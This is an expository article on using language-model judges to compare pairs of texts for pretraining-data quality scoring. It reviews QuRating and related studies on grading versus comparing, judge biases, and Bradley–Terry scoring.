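# Pairwise language-model judgements as labels of training data quality

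## What is being judged and what the labels are for

A pairwise judgement is a choice of which of two texts is better by a stated criterion, such as educational value or writing style. Researchers call a language model that makes these choices a judge. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of judgements and use them to give every text in a large collection a quality score. They then use the scores to help decide which texts a new language model learns from, in what order, or with what labels.

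*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), the first large application of the method, asked a language model, the judge, which of two texts "has more educational value" and required it to reply with a single letter, A or B. Two Wikipedia passages illustrate the resulting scores. One explains kerosene lanterns, including how a tubular lantern that tips over cuts off the oxygen to its own burner, so the flame dies within seconds. The other recounts the career of an Irish comedian whose spoof of "The Twelve Days of Christmas" reached number eight in the Irish chart in 1982. The lantern passage scored 0.99 for educational value and the comedian passage −0.94, on a scale where 0 is the corpus average and one unit is one standard deviation. These scores come from a rater model, a smaller model that learns from the judge's answers and can then grade a whole corpus with less compute, so they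 are not the judge's verdict on this pair. Most readers would agree with the ranking, but it is much less obvious that a language model learns more from the lantern passage.

### From web pages to a trained model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In pretraining it does this over trillions of tokens of ordinary text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data along with the models. Olmo 3 pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of the mix, and most of the rest came from academic PDFs and program code. Next came a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, and then a stage on long documents. Together these stages used over 90% of the compute.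 They produce a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at answering requests.

Fine-tuning supplies that practice by having the model imitate example answers to example requests. Preference training comes next in Olmo 3. Each item in its data is a preference pair, which Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe as a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 ends with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers choose the order, and Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before preference training.

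Developers train on only a small part of the web text available to them. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules cut these to 38.8 billion, removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. Developers are selective because computation is limited. Training a model with $M$ parameters on $N$ tokens takes about $6NM$ arithmetic operations, by a standard approximation, so a fixed amount of computation limits how many tokens a model of a given size can train on, and each page of spam takes the place of another page.

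### How developers chose before they had judges

Hand-written rules are the oldest method. They set thresholds on features like mean word length, the share of very common words, and repetition. They run fast and catch a lot of rubbish, but no rule about word length will separate the lantern passage from the comedian passage, because both are clean prose.

Filtering by similarity to a trusted source goes a little further. Developers train a small classifier to distinguish, for example, Wikipedia from the general web, then keep the pages that look most like Wikipedia. Olmo 3's quality classifier works this way, although its trusted examples are mainly chat data and answers to questions. Wettig and colleagues object that a whole domain is an imprecise proxy for quality. The two passages in the example support their objection, since both come from Wikipedia.

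Predictability under an existing language model is another option. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone picking evenly among nine tokens. A perplexity filter typically keeps the texts with low values. The trouble is that simple, repetitive text is very easy to predict. (Perplexity also has a separate use as a test of a finished model: the lower its perplexity on text it has never met, the better it predicts.)

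Wettig and colleagues compared these methods with random selection by training models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each and averaging the results over ten tasks. Random selection scored 44.9, better than choosing pages that resemble Wikipedia (42.9), pages with the lowest perplexity (41.7) or pages with the highest perplexity (43.5). The starting corpus had already been heavily deduplicated, so this suggests that the filters add little to cleaned data. It does not show that they are useless on raw web pages, and the experiment covers only one model size.

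A language-model judge can at least assess a text's content, but no developer can afford to run a large model over trillions of tokens. The usual solution, described in *TBDFiltering* (2026), is to train a smaller model to predict the larger model's ratings.

### Grades and comparisons

The obvious way to use a judge is to show it one text and ask for a grade, for instance from 1 to 5. Papers call this pointwise scoring, and the result is a single-text score. In a pairwise judgement, the judge only has to decide which of two texts is better.

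Wettig and colleagues tested both comparing and grading on ten documents, ranging from a Fitzgerald novel to a string of random characters, that they had ranked themselves by writing style. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Comparisons by GPT-3.5-turbo reached 0.79, and its grades on a ten-point scale reached 0.61. This is thin evidence because it rests on ten documents, an old model and the researchers' own taste, and they say that the gap will vary with the model and the prompt. *MENLO* (2025), which deals with chat answers in 47 languages, found a similar advantage. Its judge graded answers either separately or side by side, and seeing them side by side raised its accuracy at picking the preferred one by up to 18%. So part of the benefit may come from seeing a second text, whether the judge replies with a grade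 or a choice. *MuRating* (2025) argues that translation may slightly shift a text's tone and so change its grade, but is more likely to preserve the order of two translated texts.

Grading ten texts takes ten judgements, but comparing every pair takes 45. A comparison also doesn't show whether either text is good, because one text still wins when both are spam. Turning the wins into a scale requires a statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, that combines the results of many comparisons.

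The idea is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927. The English exam board AQA explains it with height, in AQA's *Comparative Judgement* (2023): people are poor at guessing how tall a stranger is and almost perfect at saying which of two strangers is taller. Pollitt (2004), in *Let’s stop marking exams*, proposed the same for exam scripts. Examiners who grade against a written standard are really comparing each script with others they remember or imagine, he argued, and those differ from one examiner to the next. When an examiner compares two real scripts, the personal standard cancels out. Suppose examiner $k$ sees a script of quality $q$ as $q - c_k$, where $c_k$ is that examiner's severity. Then

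$$(q_A - c_k) - (q_B - c_k) = q_A - q_B,$$

and a harsh examiner and a lenient one should agree on the winner. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, presented the method as a return to the kind of holistic judgement that came before marks, which are little more than two centuries old.

The cancellation removes only what the judge applies equally to both texts, and this limit matters a good deal for language models. If a judge favours academic prose and only one text is academic, that preference still affects the judgement.

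### What a label can be wrong about

Suppose the judge answers that the comedian passage has more educational value. Something has gone wrong, but there are several things it could be.

A single answer may not reflect the judge's stable opinion. The same judge may choose the other text if it is asked again or if the two texts are swapped. Wettig and colleagues therefore collected 20 answers per pair, covering both orders, and averaged them to reduce this random variation. It is harder to measure how much stability a study has achieved. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean a ranking free of random error. Their design was adaptive, so earlier results determined which essays were compared next. Bramley and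 Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic so much that random data yield values above 0.8. The reported 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that the essay ranking was reliable, though it may well have been.

A perfectly stable opinion may still differ from what informed people would say. In *Five go marking an exam question*, twelve judges compared 64 scripts that already had conventional marks. The judges were consistent, but their ranking agreed poorly with the marks. Hurried marking explained some of the gap, and the worst cases seemed to come from inadequate judging criteria. Language models can make similar errors. Wettig and colleagues noticed that some pages with high scores for educational value were about schools and universities but taught nothing. Asking the model twenty more times would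 not correct this, because the misreading is part of its stable opinion.

Finally, the judge and informed people may agree with each other and both be wrong about training value, that is, how much a model improves by training on the text. Judged quality, the quality that a judge or a rater model assigns, is at best a prediction of it. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) is careful on this point: it uses "quality" only for a classifier's predicted usefulness in pretraining, and treats even that as a proxy for benchmark results. Training value can be written down. Let $\ell(D, M, N)$ be the error on some test of a model with $M$ parameters after $N$ training steps on data $D$. The value of adding a set of texts $T$ is then

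$$V(T) = \ell(D, M, N) - \ell(D \cup T, M, N).$$

This expression includes the other data, the model size, the training length and the choice of test, but the question put to the judge includes none of them.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) show how much the value of filtering depends on model size and length of training. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample at every training budget they tried. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five. They then added documents with their words shuffled into random order. Any judge or person would reject such text, yet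 with enough training the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them. The only exception was the most extreme mixture, with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and there the model was still improving when the runs stopped.

Selection still matters for developers with ordinary budgets. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, no filtering starts to beat a standard rule-based filter at around $10^{30}$ operations. By the $6NM$ formula, that is about a million times the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. But the same page can be worth dropping for one model and keeping for another, which a fixed quality score cannot represent.

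Labels can agree closely with human judgement and still barely improve the trained model. On clear-cut pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with Wettig and colleagues 97.6% of the time about writing style and 98.2% of the time about educational value. The model they trained on texts sampled for style averaged 45.0 on the ten tasks, against 44.9 for random choice and 46.7 for educational value. Agreement with people therefore did not predict which criterion would help more. The ranking also depends on the measure, since style came out slightly ahead on perplexity on unseen text (8.90, against 8.91 for educational value and 8.96 for random choice).

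### What developers do with a score

The labels are most often used to decide whether to keep or drop a text. A rough score is enough for this, as long as it puts the text on the right side of a cutoff. Recent work also uses the score to set how often a text appears in training. In one illustration from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of web pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme and concludes that a classifier must rank documents reliably over its whole range, rather than only separate good from bad.

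A score can also set the order of training without changing which texts are selected. Wettig and colleagues trained on the same texts sorted by how much expertise a reader needs, once from easy to hard and once from hard to easy. Or a developer can keep every text and attach its score as a tag, so that the new model trains on weak writing marked as weak and can learn to distinguish it from better writing. If a tag is wrong, the text stays in the training data, but the model learns a wrong association.

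In preference training, the judge chooses the preferred answer, a job usually done by professional annotators. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 did this for part of Olmo 3's preference data, picking winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 open models. An error here does more harm than wasting a page, because a reversed label trains the model towards the worse answer.

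## Choosing the criterion and putting the question

A developer who uses a language model to label data has to decide which property to ask about, how to word the question, how much of each text to show, which model to use, and whether to ask about several properties in one query. Wettig and colleagues documented all of these choices for QuRating, and later projects reused many of them. They also had the model compare texts instead of grading each one, though the evidence for that choice is mixed.

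### Four criteria

Wettig and colleagues chose four criteria. They looked for ones that apply to many kinds of text, depend more on content than on surface features, produce few ties and overlap little with each other. To check the wording, they collected 40 documents for each criterion that they expected to win and 40 that they expected to lose, and had GPT-3.5-turbo compare every expected winner with every expected loser.

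| Criterion | The judge chooses the text that | Expected winners include | Expected losers include | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | has the more polished and beautiful style | fiction, famous speeches | spam, Yelp reviews | 97.6% |
| Facts and trivia | holds more facts, especially obscure ones | lists of fun facts, film trivia | plot summaries, poems | 91.9% |
| Educational value | explains, reasons in steps, or poses and answers questions | Khan Academy lessons, textbooks | reality-TV transcripts, gossip | 98.2% |
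| Required expertise | demands more prior knowledge | technical papers, patents | children's books, nursery rhymes | 98.5% |

These are all far pairs, in which the two texts differ greatly in quality. A judge that can tell a Khan Academy lesson from a reality-TV transcript may still do badly on close pairs, such as two competent blog posts, and a cleaned corpus contains many such pairs.

Some of the criteria also fit some kinds of text poorly, which shows in how consistent the judge's answers were. The judge gave 20 answers per pair. For writing style, at least 15 of them agreed on 77% of pairs of ordinary web pages, but on only 27% of pairs of code files from GitHub. For educational value, the figure for code was 70%. The criteria overlap, too. The judge's answers on different criteria mostly correlated at between 0.45 and 0.55, so a text that won on one tended to win on the others. Style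 and expertise were the exception, at 0.29.

Each criterion is a guess about which texts will improve a new model. Wettig and colleagues included trivia because people use language models as stores of knowledge, and they mentioned step-by-step reasoning because models answer better when they reason that way. AskLLM, one of the four sources of ratings in *MuRating*, instead asks directly whether a text contains an informative signal for pretraining a language model. That helps only if the judge can identify which texts improve a model, and it isn't obvious how it could. The criterion also affects which qualities the labels miss. The four sources in *MuRating* mostly reward factual and informational text, and the resulting rater model is weaker on stories and creative writing.

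### Wording the question

Wettig and colleagues noticed that single words in the prompt could change the judge's choices. "Beautiful" made it favour literary prose and "polished" made it favour academic prose, so they used both. Adding "trivia" made it more likely to choose facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. A short, generic system message worked better than one that described an expert in every subject. These impressions come from trying variants on a few examples, and they recommend that future work build a proper test set before refining prompts.

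The rest of the prompt tells the judge that it is seeing excerpts and must choose one even if the two are similar. It also tells the judge to ignore the texts' language, length and order.

Despite the instructions, GPT-3.5-turbo still tended to favour a text because of its position, so Wettig and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders. They controlled for length by cutting both texts to the same number of tokens. They had no such control for language, and the final scores favoured English Wikipedia pages over pages in other languages. They take this as a sign that the judge needs better debiasing, but the bias may instead come from the rater model, which produced those scores and had learned only from judgements on English Wikipedia pages.

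Adding examples to the prompt does not seem to solve the problem either. *Rating Quality of Diverse Time Series Data by Meta-learning from LLM Judgment* (2025) adapts the QuRating recipe to time series (sequences of measurements). Its prompts define each criterion and show good and bad examples, but GPT-4o-mini still favoured one position. When a developer can remove an unwanted influence by design, as with length and order, doing so is much safer than asking the judge to ignore it.

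### Excerpts, judges and separate queries

Wettig and colleagues showed the judge at most 512 tokens of each text, or somewhat under 400 English words, because GPT-3.5-turbo had difficulty deciding between two long documents and chose by position instead. Half the pairs used excerpts of exactly 512 tokens, and the other half used a random length between 256 and 512.

When excerpts are short, the judge receives only a fragment of an explanation that builds over ten pages, and the document's eventual score is an average over fragments. The limit on excerpt length was a response to the weakness of a 2023 model, and newer judges may not need it. *MuRating* still kept it with GPT-4o, and short excerpts cost less to judge.

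Wettig and colleagues also chose their judge based on price. They considered GPT-4 too expensive and paid $2,820 for GPT-3.5-turbo to judge about 250,000 pairs on all four criteria. *MuRating* used GPT-4o to judge 300,000 pairs on educational value alone, which cost $9,740, or about eleven times as much per pair and criterion.

A better judge can be worth paying for. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had three models assess 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, using five methods. They correlated the results with human reviewers' scores. Changing the model moved the correlation by 0.29 on average, and changing the method moved it by 0.27. No method worked well with all three models, so a developer cannot safely choose a question format based on results from a different judge.

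Wettig and colleagues asked about each of the four criteria in a separate query because the answers got worse when they asked about all four together, though they give no figures for this. Asking separately quadruples the number of queries, which is much less tolerable with an expensive judge than with a cheap one.

### The case for comparing

They based their decision to use comparisons on a test with ten documents that they had ranked by writing style. The test measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten documents make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, the 0.79 for comparisons means about 40 pairs right and 5 wrong, and the 0.61 for grades means about 36 right and 9 wrong.

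So the whole advantage comes to about four pairs. The reference ranking puts the abstract of a genetics paper second, a Wikipedia article on a coal shortage third and a news report fourth, and a reasonable reader could order those three differently. The comparisons were also steadier than the grades, with a standard deviation of 0.01 over three runs against 0.06, which is useful but concerns only repeatability.

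*MuRating* tests consistency on a larger scale. GPT-4o translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish. It then assessed the originals and translations in two ways, by grading each text from 1 to 10 and by comparing the texts within each pair, with repeated answers averaged. A translation should receive the same assessment as its original. Grades varied widely between languages for texts of middling quality, between about 3 and 6, but were stable at the extremes. Comparisons gave nearly the same results across languages over the whole range.

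The result appears only as a plot, so the advantage is hard to quantify. It also shows consistency across languages, not accuracy, since a judge that always chose the text with more numbers in it would pass the test. Still, the method in *MuRating* depends on consistency, because it copies the verdict on an English pair onto the translated pair.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, set out when comparing should beat grading. Suppose the judge gives a text of true quality $q$ the grade $q + \varepsilon$, where the random error $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{abs}}$. Ranking two texts by their grades involves two such errors, so the difference between the grades has noise $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{abs}}$. A direct comparison involves a single error, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{comp}}$. Comparing is then more reliable if

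$$\sigma_{\text{comp}} < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_{\text{abs}}.$$

In either case, the chance of picking the better text is $\Phi(\Delta q/\sigma)$, where $\Delta q$ is the true difference in quality, $\sigma$ is the noise of the method and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To measure the noise in grades and in pairwise comparisons, Zhao and colleagues had experts grade 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5. The judge, Qwen3-14B, then graded each piece five times and also compared pairs. Its grades rose by only 0.028 of a point for each extra point from the experts. Converted to the experts' scale, the noise was 35.65 when ranking by grades and 7.85 when comparing texts one point apart. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 4.5-fold reduction.

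The comparisons' advantage is small in practice, because both formats leave the judge close to chance on pairs that are one point apart. By the formula above, the judge would be right on 55.1% of these pairs with the comparisons' noise of 7.85, and on 51.1% with the grades' noise of 35.65. Even when the experts' grades were four points apart, the widest gap possible, the comparisons were right only 56.2% of the time, though there were just 53 such pairs. The figure of 35.65 is also very uncertain, because it comes from dividing by the slope of 0.028. The experts' grades explained 0.3% of the variation in the judge's, which puts the slope less than two standard errors from zero. The true noise of the grades could be half as large, or arbitrarily large. This judge could hardly assess creative writing in either format, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges that can.

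The contrast is larger in essay scoring. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a study by Shibata and Miyamura in which Llama-3.1-8B marked essays by learners of English. Its agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.633 when it compared essays and 0.021 when it graded them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure depends on the marks themselves as well as their order, so a judge that ordered the essays sensibly but gave nearly all of them a 4 would score very low.

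### Ties

The best-supported reason to prefer comparisons is that judges often give the same grade to responses that differ in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports on 7,000 pairs of responses that a judge both graded and compared. In 3,662 of them, the judge gave both responses the same grade although the reference standard preferred one. When it compared the responses in those pairs, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. The judge could evidently detect differences that its grades were too coarse to show.

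A stronger judge does not necessarily give finer grades. In a pre-registered test in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two models, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, assessed descriptions of simulated landings. Flash was better at ranking the descriptions but worse at grading them. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs formed from its grades were ties. Comparing descriptions worked better than grading them for both models, and the advantage was larger for Flash.

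Some texts are about equally good, and a tie is then the right answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes pairs of answers to which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same grades, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare the answers, both models still chose winners, and on many questions the winner changed between attempts. If the changes are random, averaging repeated judgements will give a low confidence margin. Averaging won't help if something irrelevant pushes the judge the same way every time.

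### Irrelevant differences

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). Their first tasks were questions with three formatting rules that a program can check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. They made more assertive, wordier or more flattering versions of responses that followed all the rules. The original and altered responses followed the rules equally well, and the prompt asked only about the rules, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

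The judges gave both versions of a response the same grade in 85% to 93% of cases when they graded them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared them directly, although the prompt allowed ties. The smaller models often chose the wordier version despite an instruction in the prompt to disregard length.

The second experiment used ordinary chat responses from the MT-Bench benchmark. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing response in a different tone without changing its content, and asked again. The comparisons reversed in about 35% of cases and the grades in about 9%. The pattern was similar for all four judges and all three changes of tone. Position bias doesn't explain the reversals, because Tripathi and colleagues combined the answers from both presentation orders.

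Grades are probably more stable than comparisons partly because they are coarser. A judge that gave every response a 5 would be perfectly stable. But a third experiment suggests that coarseness doesn't explain the whole gap. Tripathi and colleagues tested both formats on pairs in which one response followed all the rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. Both formats usually identified the better response. When the faulty response was made to sound more assertive, the accuracy of comparisons fell sharply, particularly when it broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of grades hardly changed. The grades were therefore sensitive enough to reflect the broken rules, yet tone barely affected them.

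The MT-Bench result is less clear-cut because no program can check whether rewriting a chat answer to sound more assertive or more expert changed its quality, and some of the rewrites may have been improvements. The judges were also open models from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because those models had a strong position bias.

The finding is a serious concern for training data. Comparing two texts cancels out a judge's general severity, but it also exposes the judge to every difference between them, including differences in tone unrelated to the criterion. Two random web pages nearly always differ in tone. If a confident style sways the judge, a confident page of nonsense may be preferred to a hesitant but accurate explanation, and presenting the pages in both orders will not correct this bias.

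Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, which can't happen with a single set of grades. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of cases with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Order and spread

Unlike the other experiments, Huang and Zhou's work on conference papers separates whether a method puts texts in the right order from where on the scale it puts them. In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini read only titles and abstracts. It graded each paper from 1 to 10 and made 1,160 comparisons between random pairs, or ten per paper. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into scores with the Elo system from chess, which raises a paper's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss, with larger changes when the result is unexpected.

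Grades and comparisons ordered the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the reviewers' scores were 0.422 and 0.410, a difference well within the margin of error. But the grades were much more tightly clustered, with some 97% falling between 6 and 8. With a cutoff of 6 for acceptance, the grades rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the comparisons rejected 66.4%.

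The large apparent advantage of comparisons in those decisions disappeared when Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's cutoff to reject as nearly as possible the true share of papers and repeated the test on 8,655 submissions. Agreement with the reviewers' verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance, rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for grades but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for comparisons. Grades were now slightly ahead, with about a quarter as many queries. On the smaller set, averaging five grades per paper, which takes as many queries as the comparisons did, raised the correlation to 0.482.

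Agreement of 0.112 is too low for either method to be much use in deciding on papers. Elo ratings depend on the order in which the results arrive, and Huang and Zhou acknowledge that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons would be a stronger method. They also stretched the Elo ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10, which accounts for part of the wider spread. Of the other two judges, Llama 3.3-70B ordered the papers at close to chance in both formats, and GPT-oss-120B did better with grades (0.194) than with comparisons (0.035).

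The distinction matters for data selection because a developer who keeps the best 10% of pages sets the cutoff by rank. The grades can then cluster around 7 as long as their order is right, so most of the apparent advantage of comparisons in this experiment would disappear. Ties would still be a problem. GPT-4o-mini used only five different grades for the 232 papers and gave 87 of them the highest of the five, so a single round of grading could not pick out the top 10%. Averaging several rounds breaks many of the ties, but none of these experiments tests what a developer would most want to know, which is whether averaging recovers as much as comparing does on web pages at equal cost.

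A middle course is to show the judge several texts together and ask for a grade for each, as *MENLO* does with pairs of chat answers. Huang and Zhou tried this with groups of five papers. The grades spread out more than separate grades did and ordered the papers nearly as well (0.388), but papers listed earlier received higher grades regardless of content. Judgements can also depend on which other texts are shown. When Tripathi and colleagues had judges rank three responses and then swapped one of them for another, the order of the remaining two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.

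### When to compare and when to grade

Grading suits properties that a text has or lacks regardless of which texts it is compared with. Tripathi and colleagues recommend it for judging correctness and instruction-following, and advise against comparisons when the texts in most pairs are nearly equal. Grading also suits cases where the developer needs an absolute standard, for example to remove every page with no educational content.

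Pairwise comparison suits properties without a natural scale, such as writing style, and works well for judges that give most texts similar grades. It is also a better choice than grading when a developer needs to make fine distinctions among good texts or carry verdicts from one language to another. Comparisons are easier to check because, as Wettig and colleagues point out, people can usually verify which of two texts is better but struggle to say whether a text deserves a 6 or a 7. Results vary a lot between models, so it is worth trying both formats on a few hundred pairs with the intended judge.

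Cost seems to favour grading decisively. Grading $N$ texts takes $N$ queries, and comparing every pair takes

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2},$$

so 1,000 texts need 1,000 grades or 499,500 comparisons. Each comparison also covers two texts, and asking in both orders doubles the work again. In practice nobody with a large corpus compares every pair. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which ranks exam questions by difficulty, recommends judging a small share of the pairs and combining the results with a Bradley–Terry model.

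Wettig and colleagues used only 250,000 of the about 125 billion pairs that their 500,000 documents could form, with each document appearing in exactly one pair. Asking about each pair in both orders took 500,000 prompts per criterion, as many as grading each document once, though each prompt was about twice as long. The judge's answers alone cannot rank the collection, because each document was compared with only one other, which may have been very good or very bad.

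## Turning comparisons into a score for every text

A text's share of wins is a poor score when texts are compared with different opponents, because a mediocre essay compared only with spam wins every time. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives this as the reason to use the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strengths of all the texts jointly.

### The Bradley–Terry model

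The model gives each text one number, its score $s$, and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(s_B - s_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Texts with equal scores each win half the time. A text with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 95% for a lead of 3. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Zermelo in 1929 and says Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

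Suppose a judge compares three texts, ten times per pair. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C nine times. The usual way to fit the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times text $i$ beat text $j$, these are the scores that maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

At the maximum, the number of wins that the model expects for each text equals the number it actually had. A had 16 wins, B had 10 and C had 4. The results are symmetrical, so B can be placed at 0, with A a distance $d$ above it and C the same distance below. A's 16 wins then give

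$$10\,\sigma(d) + 10\,\sigma(2d) = 16,$$

which makes $d$ about 0.97. The fitted scores are 0.97, 0 and −0.97.

With these scores, the model predicts that A beats C 87% of the time and beats B 73% of the time, whereas the observed shares were 90% and 70%. It can't match both because the 70% shares for A over B and B over C imply a total gap of 1.69 between A and C, while the direct comparisons imply 2.20. The fitted gap is 1.94. The comparisons with B therefore help to place A relative to C, and in the same way the model can rank two texts that were never compared directly.

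With thirty comparisons, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.6, so a gap of 0.97 could easily arise by chance between two equally good texts.

Adding 5 to all three scores would leave every prediction unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Researchers usually set the average score to zero. A score of 0.97 then means only that a text is 0.97 above the average for its collection.

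The fit can also fail to produce finite scores. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, raising its score would always make the results more probable, so its best score would be infinite. Ford proved in 1957, in a result cited by Fang and colleagues, that finite scores exist if and only if every way of splitting the texts into two groups leaves each group with a text that beat one from the other. The standard remedies are to penalise very large scores or to start from a prior belief that most scores are moderate.

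### What the model assumes

The model's strongest assumption is that a single number can describe a text's quality. A thousand texts form 499,500 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model has to fit all of these probabilities with only 999 independent differences in score. It cannot represent the contradictory preferences among three texts that Tripathi and colleagues found in some judges. It still gives each text one score, and the scores don't show that the judge's preferences conflicted.

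The standard fit also treats every result as independent evidence, but ten judgements of the same pair are not fully independent, because the judge's errors about those two texts can affect all of them. Comparing a text once with each of ten others usually provides more information.

In its basic form the model has no place for ties or for the order of presentation, but both are easy to add. Sports statisticians add a constant for home advantage, and the same device works for position bias:

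$$p(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(s_B - s_A + v),$$

where $v$ is the advantage of being the text shown second. For ties, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which ranks texts by how certain they sound, uses an extension from 1967 with one extra parameter for how readily the judge declares a draw.

Some errors in the model do little harm when a developer selects pages by rank. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the right order is enough for picking the best candidates, even if the probabilities implied by the scores are wrong. A developer who makes a page's chance of selection depend on the size of its score needs more than the right order.

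### How many comparisons

Scoring all texts on a single scale requires a chain of comparisons linking any two of them. If the judge compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the comparisons can't determine how the poems' scores relate to the code's.

The simplest design is to pick pairs at random. Fang and colleagues report that random pairing recovers the scores of $n$ texts once each text takes part in a number of comparisons proportional to $\log n$, which is also about the number needed to leave no text unconnected. For 500,000 texts, $\log n$ is about 13, which would mean about 3.3 million pairs. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the theory does not specify the constant of proportionality.

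Smaller collections need fewer comparisons per text. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, cite an analysis of 101 sets of human judgements, mostly of students' work, which found that about ten comparisons per item generally gave reliable scores. *Introspective X Training* (2026) used seven per text. The data in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) include 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, or about 22 per argument.

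Some comparisons also tell much more than others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about the difference between two scores is

$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first text wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 when the texts are 3 points apart, so it takes more than five lopsided comparisons to learn as much as from one even match. Asking whether a textbook beats spam is nearly a waste of money.

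### Comparing everything with one anchor

Another design compares every text with one fixed text, the anchor. It needs only $n-1$ pairs and connects the whole collection. Benchmarks that rank chat models often use one model's answers as the anchor.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. Using 22 chat models' answers to 750 prompts, they made each model the anchor in turn and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all 231 pairs of models. Middling models made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B gave a Kendall's tau of 0.957, which means 5 pairs were in the wrong order. The strongest model, o3, gave 0.818, or 21 pairs. It was also the worst anchor when the standard was a human ranking.

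The formula for information explains why. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those results don't show how the other models compare with each other. Even the most informative anchor separated two models on only 61% of prompts on average. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a small difference, where one model wins 55% of the informative cases, would take 1,012 prompts with that anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark's 750.

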